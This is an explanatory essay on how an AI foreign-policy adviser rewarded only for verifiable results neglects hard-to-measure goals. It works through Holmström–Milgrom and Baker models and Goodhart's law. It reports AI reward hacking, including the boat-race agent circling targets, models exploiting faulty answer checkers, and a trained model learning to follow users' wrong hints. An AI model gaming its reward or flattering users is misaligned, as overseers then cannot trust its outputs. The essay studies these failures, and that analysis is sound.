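# Verifiability bias: how an AI adviser rewarded for measurable results neglects goals that are hard to measure

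## Why an adviser would be rewarded only for results that can be verified

Verifiability bias is a descriptive label for an adviser's tendency to neglect goals that are hard to measure when its reward depends on results that someone can check. Economists have studied the same problem in paid workers since the early 1990s, notably in Holmström and Milgrom's model of an agent with several tasks and Baker's model of a distorted performance measure. They use the term *effort substitution* for the shift of effort from unrewarded tasks to rewarded ones, and *distortion* for a mismatch between an action's effect on the measured result and its effect on what the employer values.

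Foreign policy is a natural place to look for the problem. A foreign ministry might consult a language model that reads embassy cables, trade statistics and intelligence summaries, then recommends a course of action, such as signing a fisheries agreement now, answering a border incident with a protest, or sending an envoy in secret. Officials would make the decisions but usually follow the recommendation. This example is hypothetical, but *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) reports growing interest in language models for analysis, planning and decision support in diplomatic and military settings.

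In economic terms, the ministry is the *principal*, the party whose goals matter, and the model is the *agent*, which acts for the principal and responds to rewards. The usual difficulty is that the principal cannot directly observe what the agent does (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Contract Theory*, 2016). An employer in that position ties pay to a *performance measure*, a quantity it can observe, such as a company's profit.

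### Reward, policy and proxy

The language model's designer, who acts for the ministry, trains it using a *reward*, a number attached to each output that is higher for better ones. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several recommendations for the same situation, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring recommendations more likely. The result is a *policy*, which here means the model's way of turning a situation into a recommendation, not a foreign policy.

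A model can develop this bias without wanting anything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that training an AI system on the wrong reward creates a conflict of interest much like the one between employer and employee. They concede that the comparison looks weak at first, since a worker arrives with private interests and an AI system has only the goal that its designer sets. But the designer sets that goal through a reward, which may differ from what the designer meant. In their example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to collect points by circling the targets on the course, and it never finished the race.

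Points were a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer cared about. The ministry needs one too, because nobody can directly measure the country's security and standing over the next thirty years. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

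In the simplest case, a measure misleads even though nobody behaves badly. Let the measured score of a recommendation be *M* = *G* + *X*, where *G* is its true value and *X* is random noise that the agent does not control. Choosing recommendations with high *M* then favours lucky ones as well as good ones. If *G* and *X* both follow a bell curve and vary equally, a recommendation that scores ten points above average is expected to be only five points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional effect. In the extremal effect, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a ministry that has always signed three treaties a year knows little about what signing forty would do for it. In the causal effect, someone changes the measure without advancing the goal, such as by splitting one treaty into five. In the adversarial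 effect, another party exploits the measure for its own goals, which is a common risk in diplomacy.

### What a neighbour can fake

Suppose the designer chooses the obvious proxy, "good relations", and scores it by the tone of a neighbouring state's public statements. Every few months the designer retrains the model on how its past recommendations turned out. The neighbour is a *counterparty*, a state or organisation that deals with the ministry and may exploit what it knows about how the adviser is rewarded. Its diplomats work out the scoring rule, so they praise the ministry after each concession and speak coldly of it after each refusal. At the next retraining, recommendations to concede earn higher rewards than recommendations to refuse, and the model starts to recommend more concessions. The ministry's index of good relations rises throughout, although the neighbour has given nothing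 in return except praise.

Game theorists call such statements *cheap talk*, meaning talk that does not directly affect anyone's payoff. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) illustrate when it carries information with the example of a firm that must place a new employee, Sally, in either a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows her own ability and the firm does not. In one version, a highly able Sally gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the other, while a less able Sally gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the undemanding one. She has no reason to lie, so the firm can simply ask her. But if a less able Sally also gets 2 from the demanding job, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim high ability whatever the truth is, and the firm learns nothing from the claim. A neighbour that wants to look friendly whatever its plans is in the same position as Sally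 in this second version. Wolitzky's lecture notes, also titled *Cheap Talk* (2024), state the general result that if the listener can only say yes or no, and the speaker always wants a yes, messages are uninformative in every equilibrium.

A *costly signal* avoids this difficulty. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* gives the standard account, in which a resolved party sets itself apart by accepting a loss that an unresolved party is unlikely to accept. Suppose the neighbour gains *B* from being believed, and would lose *f* by some act if it is friendly and *h* if it is hostile. The act tells the two apart when *f* < *B* < *h*. With warm words, both losses are zero, so either kind of neighbour would say them. But if a state pulls two divisions back from the border, it gives up little unless it plans to attack, in which case it loses its starting position.

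A payment is slightly different. It need not reveal a government's intentions, since a given sum may cost a friendly and a hostile government the same, but nobody can fake money that has arrived in an account. A designer worried about manipulation could therefore reward the adviser only for evidence that the counterparty could not have produced without taking the action itself. This would include troop withdrawals that satellites can photograph, ratified treaties and cleared payments, but not communiqués about friendship.

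AI developers have adopted a similar rule for their own reasons. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the Chinese company DeepSeek scored answers by fixed rules wherever it could because such rules resist manipulation. For its next reasoning model, the company chose not to use any neural reward models, which learn to predict how good an answer is, on reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that these reward models had proved open to *reward hacking* in large-scale training, meaning that, as in the boat race, the system being trained could score highly without achieving the intended result.

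Cheap talk can sometimes be informative, however. Situations like Sally's first are as real as those like her second, and Farrell and Rabin add that when a speaker wants to exaggerate only somewhat, talk can still convey a rough version of the truth. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) models a crisis in which a threatened state can back down or stand firm, but can also arm, find new allies or strike first. In that setting, even an adversary's cheap talk can change what others believe about its intentions, presumably because states are reluctant to make idle threats that may provoke such responses.

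A rule against rewarding words doesn't throw all of this information away, because it limits only what the adviser is rewarded for, and the adviser may still read anything. If a certain kind of private assurance tends to come before real withdrawals, a model rewarded for withdrawals will learn to treat the assurance as evidence that a withdrawal is likely. However, the rule does discard any value that friendly relations have apart from the checkable results they lead to.

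### A court's check and a program's check

"Verifiable" has two technical meanings, and arguments that carry results from economics over to AI can slide from one to the other.

In contract theory, a result is verifiable if a court, or whoever else enforces the contract, can confirm it. This is a stricter requirement than observability, which means only that the parties themselves can see the result. *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart's Nobel lecture (2017), gives the example of a coal mine and the power plant next to it. Both may know what the coal costs to dig, but if that cost is "merely observable" to them and no judge can establish it, they cannot straightforwardly write a contract that ties the price to it. Similarly, governments write elaborate contracts for private prisons that cover food, hygiene, health care and education, but Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued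 that these contracts remain seriously incomplete on the use of force by guards and the quality of staff. A contractor can therefore save money by hiring unqualified guards without breaching the contract. By the same logic, the three economists concluded that governments should not hand foreign policy to private contractors.

In machine learning, a result is verifiable if a program can check it. The program compares a final answer with an answer key, or runs code against tests, and returns a 1 or a 0. Language models trained on verifiable results learn from this number as their reward.

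The ministry's designer does not have to defend a reward in court, because the reward is an entry in a training run and the model cannot sue over it. If an ambassador with thirty years in the region believes that trust has grown, the designer can base the reward on that belief. An employer could not safely do this in a contract that an employee might dispute. The designer still faces three practical obstacles: cost, error and manipulation.

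The most mundane reason is cost. Training requires a score for every recommendation the model tries, and an ambassador has little time to score them. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that a programmed check is cheap to run and needs no human labelling.

Programs that check answers also make mistakes. A checker that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2". In one audit in the survey, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the correct one. Some models can still learn when many of the rewards are wrong. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, one model reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. A different model's performance collapsed with 30% flipped.

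Checker errors that a model can exploit do far more damage than those it can't, because training reinforces outputs that trigger them. Egashira and colleagues rigged a checker for arithmetic problems so that it wrongly rewarded answers containing "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with an unrigged checker. Gupta and Joshi conclude from comparisons like this that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. The designer may not notice the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that reward can rise while correctness falls, and that what the designer sees during training is generally not enough to detect the mistakes that the checker accepts. The paper's remedy requires separate audits of whether answers are correct.

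This evidence counts against using an ambassador's opinion as a check. The opinion may be right more often than not, but its mistakes are not random, because a charming host can cause them on purpose, and so can an adviser that learns which briefings please ambassadors. For an AI adviser, then, a verifiable result is best understood as one that a procedure or a third party can check without relying on the word of those who gain from it. Results can meet this standard to different degrees and take more or fewer resources to check, whereas a court's ruling is closer to yes or no.

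### Why some goals resist verification

Goals fail this test for different reasons, and it would be a mistake to treat them all as simply "intangible".

Trust is hard to observe because it consists of what officials in another capital expect and intend, and they have reasons to hide both. Pozniak and Sania point out that foreign policy preferences are partly private and that states deliberately misrepresent them. A designer could measure outward signs, such as the number of meetings or the warmth of toasts, but officials can produce most of these whether or not they trust each other. Pozniak and Sania also observe that trust is critical to successful negotiations and that existing evaluations rarely measure it.

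Resilience is easier to see, since anyone can inspect a grain reserve or a second gas pipeline, but its benefit comes late or consists of a harm that never happens. Suppose a pipeline pays for itself only if the main supplier cuts off deliveries, and the chance of a cut-off is 2% a year. A five-year training record will then contain no cut-off about 90% of the time (0.98 to the fifth power). Such a record shows the pipeline's cost and no benefit, so the adviser that recommended it looks worse than one that did not. Even when a crisis does come and the country gets through it, nobody can observe what would have happened without the pipeline.

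Quiet diplomacy loses its value when someone discloses it. A foreign leader may privately accept a compromise that rivals at home would punish if they learned of it. The ministry may know exactly what its envoy agreed to and whether the other side kept its word. But to reward an AI adviser for the agreement, the designer has to put it in a training record that engineers, contractors and auditors may read, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Pozniak and Sania remark that the records most useful for judging an AI system in this field are the ones states are least willing to release.

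Little public research evaluates AI systems on statecraft. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records of AI research and found 12 papers that do. Five dealt with real-world questions, and the other seven used stand-ins such as the board game *Diplomacy*. There may also be classified work that such a search would not find. Pozniak and Sania worry that public evaluations scored strictly on outcomes build in a transactional idea of negotiation, and that developers who use those scores as a guide will reward the wrong behaviour in later models.

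If the designer rewards the adviser for warm words from the neighbour, the neighbour can steer it with compliments. Rewarding only withdrawals, treaties and payments prevents this, but it also removes any direct reason for the adviser to recommend a patient visit, a spare pipeline or a secret envoy. Some of these will still earn reward indirectly, since trust sometimes leads to a treaty. How much the adviser neglects them depends on how often that happens, and on whether attention to one goal reduces attention to another. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI and argues that an agent with limited resources will systematically put too little effort into whatever its evaluation leaves out. If that holds for the ministry's adviser, rewarding only verifiable results will protect it from deception but also bias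 its advice.

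## Holmström and Milgrom's model of an agent with several tasks

How badly an agent neglects an unrewarded task depends on whether work on the rewarded task interferes with it. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) modelled this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Economists' earlier model of a worker with a single task implied that employers should tie pay to performance wherever they have a decent measure of it, but many employees receive a fixed wage even where such measures exist.

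Their leading example was a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills that standardised tests cover, and preferred a flat salary. A model with one task can't represent the opponents' worry, because the teacher has no other task to drop.

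### Effort, pay and risk

The agent decides how much effort to put into each of several tasks. This choice is represented by a list, or vector, *t* = (*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ), whose entries can be thought of as hours. The effort costs the agent *C*(*t*), expressed in money, and brings the principal a benefit *B*(*t*). Each additional hour costs the agent more than the one before.

The principal can't see the agent's hours, only signals that each equal the effort on a task plus noise: *x*₁ = *t*₁ + *ε*₁, where *ε*₁ follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance *s*². Some tasks may have no signal. The principal need not observe the benefit *B* either.

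Pay is a straight-line function of the signals, *w* = *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*, where *b* is a fixed salary and each *a* is the reward rate, or incentive strength, for one task. Because the signals are noisy, a high reward rate makes the agent's income uncertain, and *r* measures how much the agent dislikes this uncertainty. If only the signal for task 1 carries a reward, the uncertainty costs the agent the equivalent of ½·*r*·*a*₁²·*s*² in money. The principal bears this cost, because an agent who faces a riskier wage will ask for a higher salary. The salary only divides the gains between the two, so the best contract maximizes the total, *B* − *C* − ½·*r*·*a*₁²·*s*².

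Making pay rise in a straight line with results has a justification beyond convenience. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Near the end of a month, she has a reason to push sales into the next one if the target is out of reach or she has already met it. A flat commission on every sale removes that reason. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1987 that when an agent can watch results accumulate and adjust, the best contract under their assumptions is a straight line in the final total. They thought the model fitted pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and admitted to applying it beyond that because it was so easy to work with.

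Under such a contract, the agent adds hours to each task until the marginal cost of another hour equals the reward for it. In symbols, *a*₁ = *C*₁ and *a*₂ = *C*₂, where *C*₁ is the marginal cost of task 1, the rate at which *C* rises with *t*₁, and *C*₂ is the same for task 2. A task without a signal has a reward rate of zero, so the agent works on it only until another hour would become a burden.

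### The best reward rate when one task has no measure

In this example, the agent has two tasks, and the principal can measure only task 1. For a teacher, task 1 would be teaching basic skills and task 2 would be teaching higher-order thinking. The solution depends on *r*, *s*² and five other quantities. *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what an extra hour on each task is worth to the principal. *C*₁₁ is how fast the marginal cost of task 1 rises as the agent does more of it, and *C*₂₂ is the same for task 2. *C*₁₂ is how much an hour on one task raises the marginal cost of an hour on the other. If *C*₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete, for example because both tire the agent. If it is negative, doing one makes the other easier.

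When the principal induces a little more of task 1, the agent still keeps the marginal cost of the unpaid task 2 at zero. If each extra hour on task 1 raises that marginal cost by *C*₁₂, the agent cuts task 2 by *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ hours to bring it back down. This fraction measures effort substitution in the model. For each extra hour of task 1, the principal gains *B*₁ and loses *B*₂·*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂.

Against this stand two costs. The extra hour costs the agent *C*₁, which equals *a*₁. (The change in task 2 costs the agent nothing at the margin, since *C*₂ is zero.) And to bring the extra hour about, the principal has to raise the reward rate by *C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂, which adds *r*·*s*²·*a*₁ times that amount to the cost of risk. At the best reward rate the gain equals the two costs:

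*B*₁ − *B*₂·*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ = *a*₁ + *r*·*s*²·*a*₁·(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)

Solving for *a*₁ gives Holmström and Milgrom's formula:

*a*₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂·*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*·*s*²·(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

Suppose an hour of the measured task is worth 10 and an hour of the unmeasured one is worth 8, with *C*₁₁ = *C*₂₂ = 2, *C*₁₂ = 1 and *r*·*s*² = 0.5. The top of the fraction is 10 − 8 × ½ = 6, and the bottom is 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. The best reward rate is therefore about 3.4, compared with the 10 that each hour of measured work is worth. Changing one or two of these numbers at a time shows how the best rate depends on them.

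| Relation between the tasks | *B*₂ | *C*₁₂ | *r*·*s*² | Best *a*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, noisy measure | 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Competing, noisy measure | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| Competing, perfect measure | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Competing, perfect measure, unmeasured task worth more | 24 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Helping each other, perfect measure | 8 | −1 | 0 | 14 |

If task 1 could be measured perfectly, a principal who considered only that task would pay its full value of 10. In the model, the optimal pay is 6, because each hour of work on task 1 displaces half an hour of unmeasured work worth 8 an hour. Measuring task 1 more accurately doesn't close this gap.

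Suppose an agent's cost of effort is *t*₁² + *t*₂² + *t*₁*t*₂ − 12*t*₁ − 12*t*₂ + 48, which has the second derivatives used above, and the benefit is 10*t*₁ + 8*t*₂. With no reward, the agent works four hours on each task, and the surplus (benefit minus cost) is 72. At a reward rate of 6, the agent works eight hours on the measured task and two on the unmeasured one, and the surplus rises to 84. At a rate of 10, the agent works ten hours and forty minutes on the measured task and only forty minutes on the other, and the surplus falls to about 79. So a reward rate set without regard to task 2 can still beat no reward, but it is too high.

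When the unmeasured task is worth 24 an hour, the best rate is −2, which means the principal should fine the agent for good measured results. In practice, such a fine would give the agent a reason to make its measured results worse. Holmström and Milgrom point out that if an agent can lower its measured performance at no cost, it may be best to offer no incentive, even for a desirable task that the principal can measure perfectly.

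In the last row, the sign of *C*₁₂ changes, so each hour of measured work now brings half an hour of unmeasured work with it. The principal should therefore pay 14, more than the measured hour is worth by itself. The right payment depends on whether the tasks compete or help each other for the agent. In the case of a teacher, it depends on whether teaching creative thinking makes it easier or harder to teach arithmetic, and not directly on whether creative thinking helps students learn arithmetic.

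Risk, by contrast, matters less than its place in the formula suggests. If *r* is zero, the denominator becomes 1 and the numerator doesn't change. A training algorithm that maximises average reward treats a gamble and a sure thing as equal if they have the same average, so *r* is presumably close to zero for an AI adviser. Its designer would face the version of the problem with the answer 6, and noise would not be the cause of the remaining distortion.

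Some economists doubt that tasks have to interact for incentive problems to arise. Sato and Kamiya, in *A Multitask Model Without Any Externalities*, find that a fixed wage can be best for the principal, and that holding back effort on one task can bring out effort on the other, even when the tasks are linked in neither cost nor production. Baker's model also produces distortion without competition between tasks, through a different mechanism. A negative *C*₁₂ therefore helps the designer but doesn't rule out distortion.

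### Why a home contractor gets no bonus for punctuality

Builders who remodel homes often finish late, which can badly disrupt a household. Yet homeowners seldom offer a contractual bonus for finishing on time, as commercial construction contracts commonly do. Holmström and Milgrom attribute the difference to the other things homeowners want from a builder, such as courtesy, attention to detail and good advice. Homeowners mostly cannot specify and monitor quality the way commercial buyers can.

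Their Proposition 1 makes three assumptions about this case. First, the unmeasured task is essential, so the job is worth nothing if the contractor spends no time on it, however punctual the contractor is. Second, the tasks compete perfectly, meaning that the contractor's cost *C* depends only on the total hours worked. Third, the contractor enjoys or doesn't mind working up to *T* hours but dislikes working longer, so *C* is lowest at *T*. Under these assumptions, the best straight-line contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

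The proof compares a zero bonus with a positive and a negative one. With a zero bonus, the contractor earns a fixed wage, works *T* hours, the most comfortable amount, and doesn't mind how they are divided. The homeowner can therefore get the best division by asking for it. The job has a positive value under that division, and the surplus is this value minus *C*(*T*).

If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, the contractor spends every hour on speed, because an hour on speed is as tiring as an hour on detail but only speed adds to the contractor's pay. Detail is essential, so without it the job is worth zero. The surplus is then zero minus the cost of the hours and of any risk. That cost is at least *C*(*T*), the minimum of *C*, so the homeowner and contractor together are worse off than under the fixed wage.

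A fine for punctuality does no better. The contractor would spend *T* hours on detail and none on speed. The homeowner could have asked for that division under the fixed wage, but chose the best one instead. There are no other cases to consider. The argument does not depend on risk aversion, which only makes the bad contracts a little worse.

Suppose the job is worth *B* = 4√(*t*₁·*t*₂), where *t*₁ is the time spent on punctuality and *t*₂ the time spent on quality, and the contractor willingly works ten hours. If the contractor splits the hours evenly, the job is worth 4√25 = 20. With a bonus of one cent per unit of punctuality, the contractor spends all ten hours on punctuality and the job is worth 0. With a bigger bonus, the job is still worth 0 and the contractor is also more tired.

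No real builder would react so strongly to a cent. The jump comes from the assumption that the tasks are perfect substitutes. With the gentler cost function of the earlier example, a moderate bonus moved only some of the hours. The proposition is better read as a limiting case. The closer two tasks come to drawing on a single pool of attention, and the more the job depends on the unmeasured one, the weaker the best incentive becomes. Holmström and Milgrom also mention a more ordinary explanation for the missing clause, which is that homeowners keep changing the design and each change would void the deadline.

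### Weak incentives, rules and separate jobs

If a principal can't reward the unmeasured task, it can still encourage it by weakening the reward for the competing task, so that the agent gives up less by switching. Economists call weak incentives *low-powered*. Holmström came to favour them inside firms after a youthful mistake. As a planner at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom, he had wanted factories to pay for their borrowing at prices set partly by something like a market. In his lecture, he calls attempts to bring the market inside the firm "generally misguided". One of his examples is BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive. Successful exploration is easy to measure, but it is hard to monitor whether crews strictly follow safety rules. He thinks this encouragement was probably one of several causes of the spill.

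Employees on fixed pay still have an incentive to seek promotion, and their superiors can see some of their results more easily than others. Holmström expects ambition to make them neglect hard-to-see work, just as commissions do. He suggests that a firm can reduce this neglect by promoting on seniority.

An agent with low-powered incentives earns little from the principal's work and may spend time on private business instead. Holmström and Milgrom assume that an employer can forbid a private activity but can't limit the hours spent on it. Whether to forbid it can then depend on how strongly the employer rewards the main job. Suppose an hour of the employer's work is worth 10, and *t* hours on a private project are worth 16*t* − 2*t*² to the worker. A worker who earns 8 an hour from the employer will stop after two hours on the project. Those hours produce 24, whereas the employer's task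 would have produced 20, so the employer should allow the project and can recover part of the gain through a lower salary. A worker who earns only 2 an hour will spend three and a half hours on the same project, producing 31.5 instead of 35, so the employer should forbid it.

The model gives an unusually favorable account of bureaucracy. When performance is hard to measure, an employer can't safely reward it, so rigid rules, fixed hours and bans on outside work take the place of rewards. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom than an official on a salary, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to get back to work.

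Ownership is another substitute. Suppose the agent produces output, which the principal can measure, and also looks after an asset whose change in value nobody can measure, such as customers' goodwill. If the firm owns the asset, a commission on output makes the agent neglect it, so the firm should pay a fixed wage. If the agent owns the asset, the agent profits from its growth and may even take too much care of it at the expense of output, so the contract needs a strong reward for output. Holmström and Milgrom find this pattern in fast food. Franchisees of chains such as McDonald's and Burger King paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive, though the restaurants were otherwise very similar. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein's studies of electronics firms also fit the model. The best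 predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent representatives was the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales. In the model, employed staff would have weaker commissions than independent representatives.

The most ambitious remedy is to split the job. An agent with several tasks favours whichever pays best per hour, and so will do them all only if each pays the same. If one task's measure is very noisy, it then becomes expensive to reward any of them strongly. Holmström and Milgrom divide a large number of small tasks between two identical agents and look for the cheapest arrangement. Only one agent should be responsible for each task, since the principal would otherwise pay two people to bear the same risk. One agent should take all the tasks that are easy to measure and work hard under strong incentives, while the other takes those that are hard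 to measure, with weaker incentives and a lighter load. Although the agents are identical, their jobs should differ this much because mixing the tasks would spoil the incentives in both jobs. Holmström notes that in education this could mean having specialist teachers teach social and other soft skills, without holding them responsible for narrow test results.

Holmström and Milgrom were cautious about this result. Their model lets the principal divide work freely, but a factory often can't separate speed from quality, because the same worker supplies both. It also leaves out tasks that complement each other. Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, reaches a partly opposite result from different assumptions. He assumes that workers are indifferent to risk, can lose only a limited amount, and learn things after signing that the firm doesn't know. In his model, firms narrow jobs to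 stop workers from gaming the reward system, but they have less reason to do so as the tasks become closer substitutes. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, firms separate tasks because the tasks compete with each other. Balmaceda also finds less need for narrow jobs when workers have moral standards. The case for splitting an adviser's job therefore depends on details that nobody has established for human or artificial advisers.

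### Who does the unpaid work in a trained model?

The fixed wage in Proposition 1 works only if the contractor willingly gives some hours without incentive pay and follows the homeowner's wishes when indifferent. If the contractor gave no hours willingly, neither a fixed wage nor a bonus would produce anything. A contractor who split the ten hours at random would still produce about 15.7 on average in the example above, but one who found speed even slightly more pleasant than detail would produce nothing. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge that earlier models did not need such goodwill. With a single task, what an agent does without incentive pay doesn't affect the best contract, but when there are several, an unmeasured task may get done only if the agent is willing to do it without incentive pay.

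A language model does not enjoy any of its work, so its effort on unrewarded tasks must have another source. Wang and Huang model this with an AI system that divides a fixed budget of effort among several aspects of quality. A parameter *λ* between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. The system acts as if the weight of an evaluated aspect were *λ* times its reward plus (1 − *λ*) times its true value, and the weight of an omitted aspect were only (1 − *λ*) times its true value. If two aspects are equally valuable, only one is rewarded, at its true value, and quality grows with the square root of effort, then the omitted aspect gets 20% of the effort at *λ* = 0.5, instead of half, and about 1% at *λ* = 0.9. The neglect is gradual, unlike the contractor's all-or-nothing response, because returns diminish on each aspect.

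The factor (1 − *λ*) stands for a goal that the system has internalised, and Wang and Huang estimate it from behaviour without saying where it resides. It could plausibly reside in the model as it was before training on the reward. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the designer trains the model on a reward learned from people's preferences and penalises it for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the same model at an earlier stage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, says that the reference policy carries fluency, instruction-following and a sense of which responses are reasonable. The model can have these qualities even if the reward does not depend on them.

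*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the formula for the policy that this kind of training aims at. The new probability of a response *y* is its old probability multiplied by e^(*β*·*r*(*y*)), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here *r*(*y*) is the reward for the response (no longer the agent's dislike of risk), and *β* is how strongly the training favours higher rewards. If every response earned the same reward, the counterpart of a fixed wage, the model would not change. If only two responses earn the same reward, the odds between them don't change. The indifferent contractor does what the homeowner prefers, but the trained model chooses between equally rewarded responses as it was already inclined to, so its choice is only as good as that inclination.

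The same formula shows what happens to behaviour that the reward ignores. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when training pressure is weak, such behaviour becomes more common if it tends to occur in the original model's high-reward responses and less common if it tends to occur in low-reward ones. The change has the same sign as the *covariance* between the behaviour and the reward. The sign of this covariance is a trained model's closest counterpart to the sign of *C*₁₂, and it does not depend on fatigue or limited hours.

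Suppose that before reward training an adviser recommends a patient visit in half of its answers, and that the reward is 1 for a treaty and 0 otherwise. Let a treaty follow 20% of the answers with a visit and 60% of those without. The share of answers recommending a visit falls from 50% to about 40% with *β* = 1, and to about 28% with *β* = 3. It never falls below 25%, the share of visits among answers that led to a treaty before training. If the two treaty rates were swapped, training on treaties alone would raise the share of visits towards 75%. The limit therefore depends on how often patient visits and treaties occur together.

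Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, observed such shifts in two experiments. They first trained a simple artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on the quality of an answer, not on a separate trait that the researchers had linked to quality. The trait spread when they had made it more common among good answers and declined when they had made it less common. They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, where each question carried a hint from a user and only correct answers were rewarded. If the training hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. The reward had never favoured agreement with the user, but agreement had often coincided with being right. This second experiment shows how much an unrewarded habit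 can change, but the first is the closer parallel to a neglected goal because the trait declined there.

All of this assumes that something keeps the trained model near its starting point. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty for moving away a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without repairing the reward. It adds that some recent large-scale training works without the penalty, including training on rule-based rewards, the kind a designer would use for verifiable results. A model trained this way still starts from its old habits, but nothing in its reward pulls it back to them. The ministry's designer could at least look for trouble beforehand by having the original model produce many recommendations and checking whether those that favour visits, reserves and quiet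 envoys tend to score below the rest.

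## Baker's model of a distorted performance measure

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that a reward can misdirect an agent even when the agent has only one task, has plenty of time for it and is indifferent to risk. In the standard one-task model, such an agent poses no problem. As Autor (2003) explains in *Monitoring, Measurement and Risk*, the employer can pay the agent the full value of each extra unit of output and charge a fixed fee for the job. But this works only if pay can depend on what the employer values. Baker asked what contract is best when pay can depend only on some other measure.

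### An agent who knows when the measure is easy to raise

The principal cares about a value *V*, such as the country's long-run security, which no contract can specify. The agent's pay can depend only on a performance measure *P*, such as agreements signed. Each hour of the agent's effort adds *v* to the value and *p* to the measure, so *e* hours produce *V* = *v*·*e* and *P* = *p*·*e*. Both *v* and *p* depend on circumstances, such as whether the neighbouring government is secure. Neither side knows these circumstances when they sign the contract. The agent learns them before acting but the principal doesn't, so the principal can't order the right amount of work for the circumstances.

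The agent receives a salary plus *b* for each unit of *P*. (In Holmström and Milgrom's model *b* was the salary, but here it is the reward rate.) If *e* hours of effort cost the agent ½*e*², one more hour brings in *b*·*p* and costs *e*, so the agent works *e* = *b*·*p* hours. The surplus in those circumstances is the value minus the cost, *b*·*v*·*p* − ½*b*²·*p*². Writing E for the average over all circumstances, the average surplus is *b*·E[*vp*] − ½*b*²·E[*p*²], which is highest at

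*b*\* = E[*vp*] / E[*p*²]

Baker chooses the units so that *v* and *p* both average 1. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so E[*vp*] = 1 + *ρ*·*σ*ᵥ·*σ*ₚ, where *σ*ᵥ and *σ*ₚ are the standard deviations of *v* and *p*, and *ρ* is their correlation. Similarly, E[*p*²] = 1 + *σ*ₚ². The best reward rate is therefore

*b*\* = (*ρ*·*σ*ᵥ·*σ*ₚ + 1) / (*σ*ₚ² + 1)

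The formula is exact for the quadratic cost used here and approximate for other cost functions. If *p* always equals *v*, the best rate is 1 and the agent does exactly what the principal would want. If *p* varies independently of *v*, *ρ* is zero and the best rate falls as *p* becomes more variable, from 0.8 when *σ*ₚ is 0.5 to 0.2 when *σ*ₚ is 2.

Baker's own example, which Autor retells, has two equally likely situations. In a diplomatic version, half the time the neighbour's government is about to fall. It signs quickly but its successor may ignore the agreement, so an hour of work adds 10 to the measure and only 5 to the value. The rest of the time the government is secure. It bargains hard and keeps its word, so an hour adds 5 to the measure and 10 to the value.

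An hour of work adds 7.5 on average to both value and measured performance, but the agent works hardest when an hour adds less value. A designer who compared only the averages would miss this and think the measure perfect. At the best rate, 0.8, the agent spends eight hours on the failing government and four on the secure one, for an average surplus of 20. If the principal could reward value directly, the agent would spend five hours on the failing government and ten on the secure one, for an average surplus of 31.25. The best rate is positive even though *v* and *p* are perfectly negatively correlated, because some work in both situations is better than none.

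Suppose instead that the agent couldn't tell the two governments apart. At a rate of 1 it would work 7.5 hours each time, and the surplus would be about 28. So in this example an adviser that is better at predicting who will sign serves the ministry worse. The principal wants the agent to use its knowledge, but the reward encourages it to use that knowledge only to find signatures.

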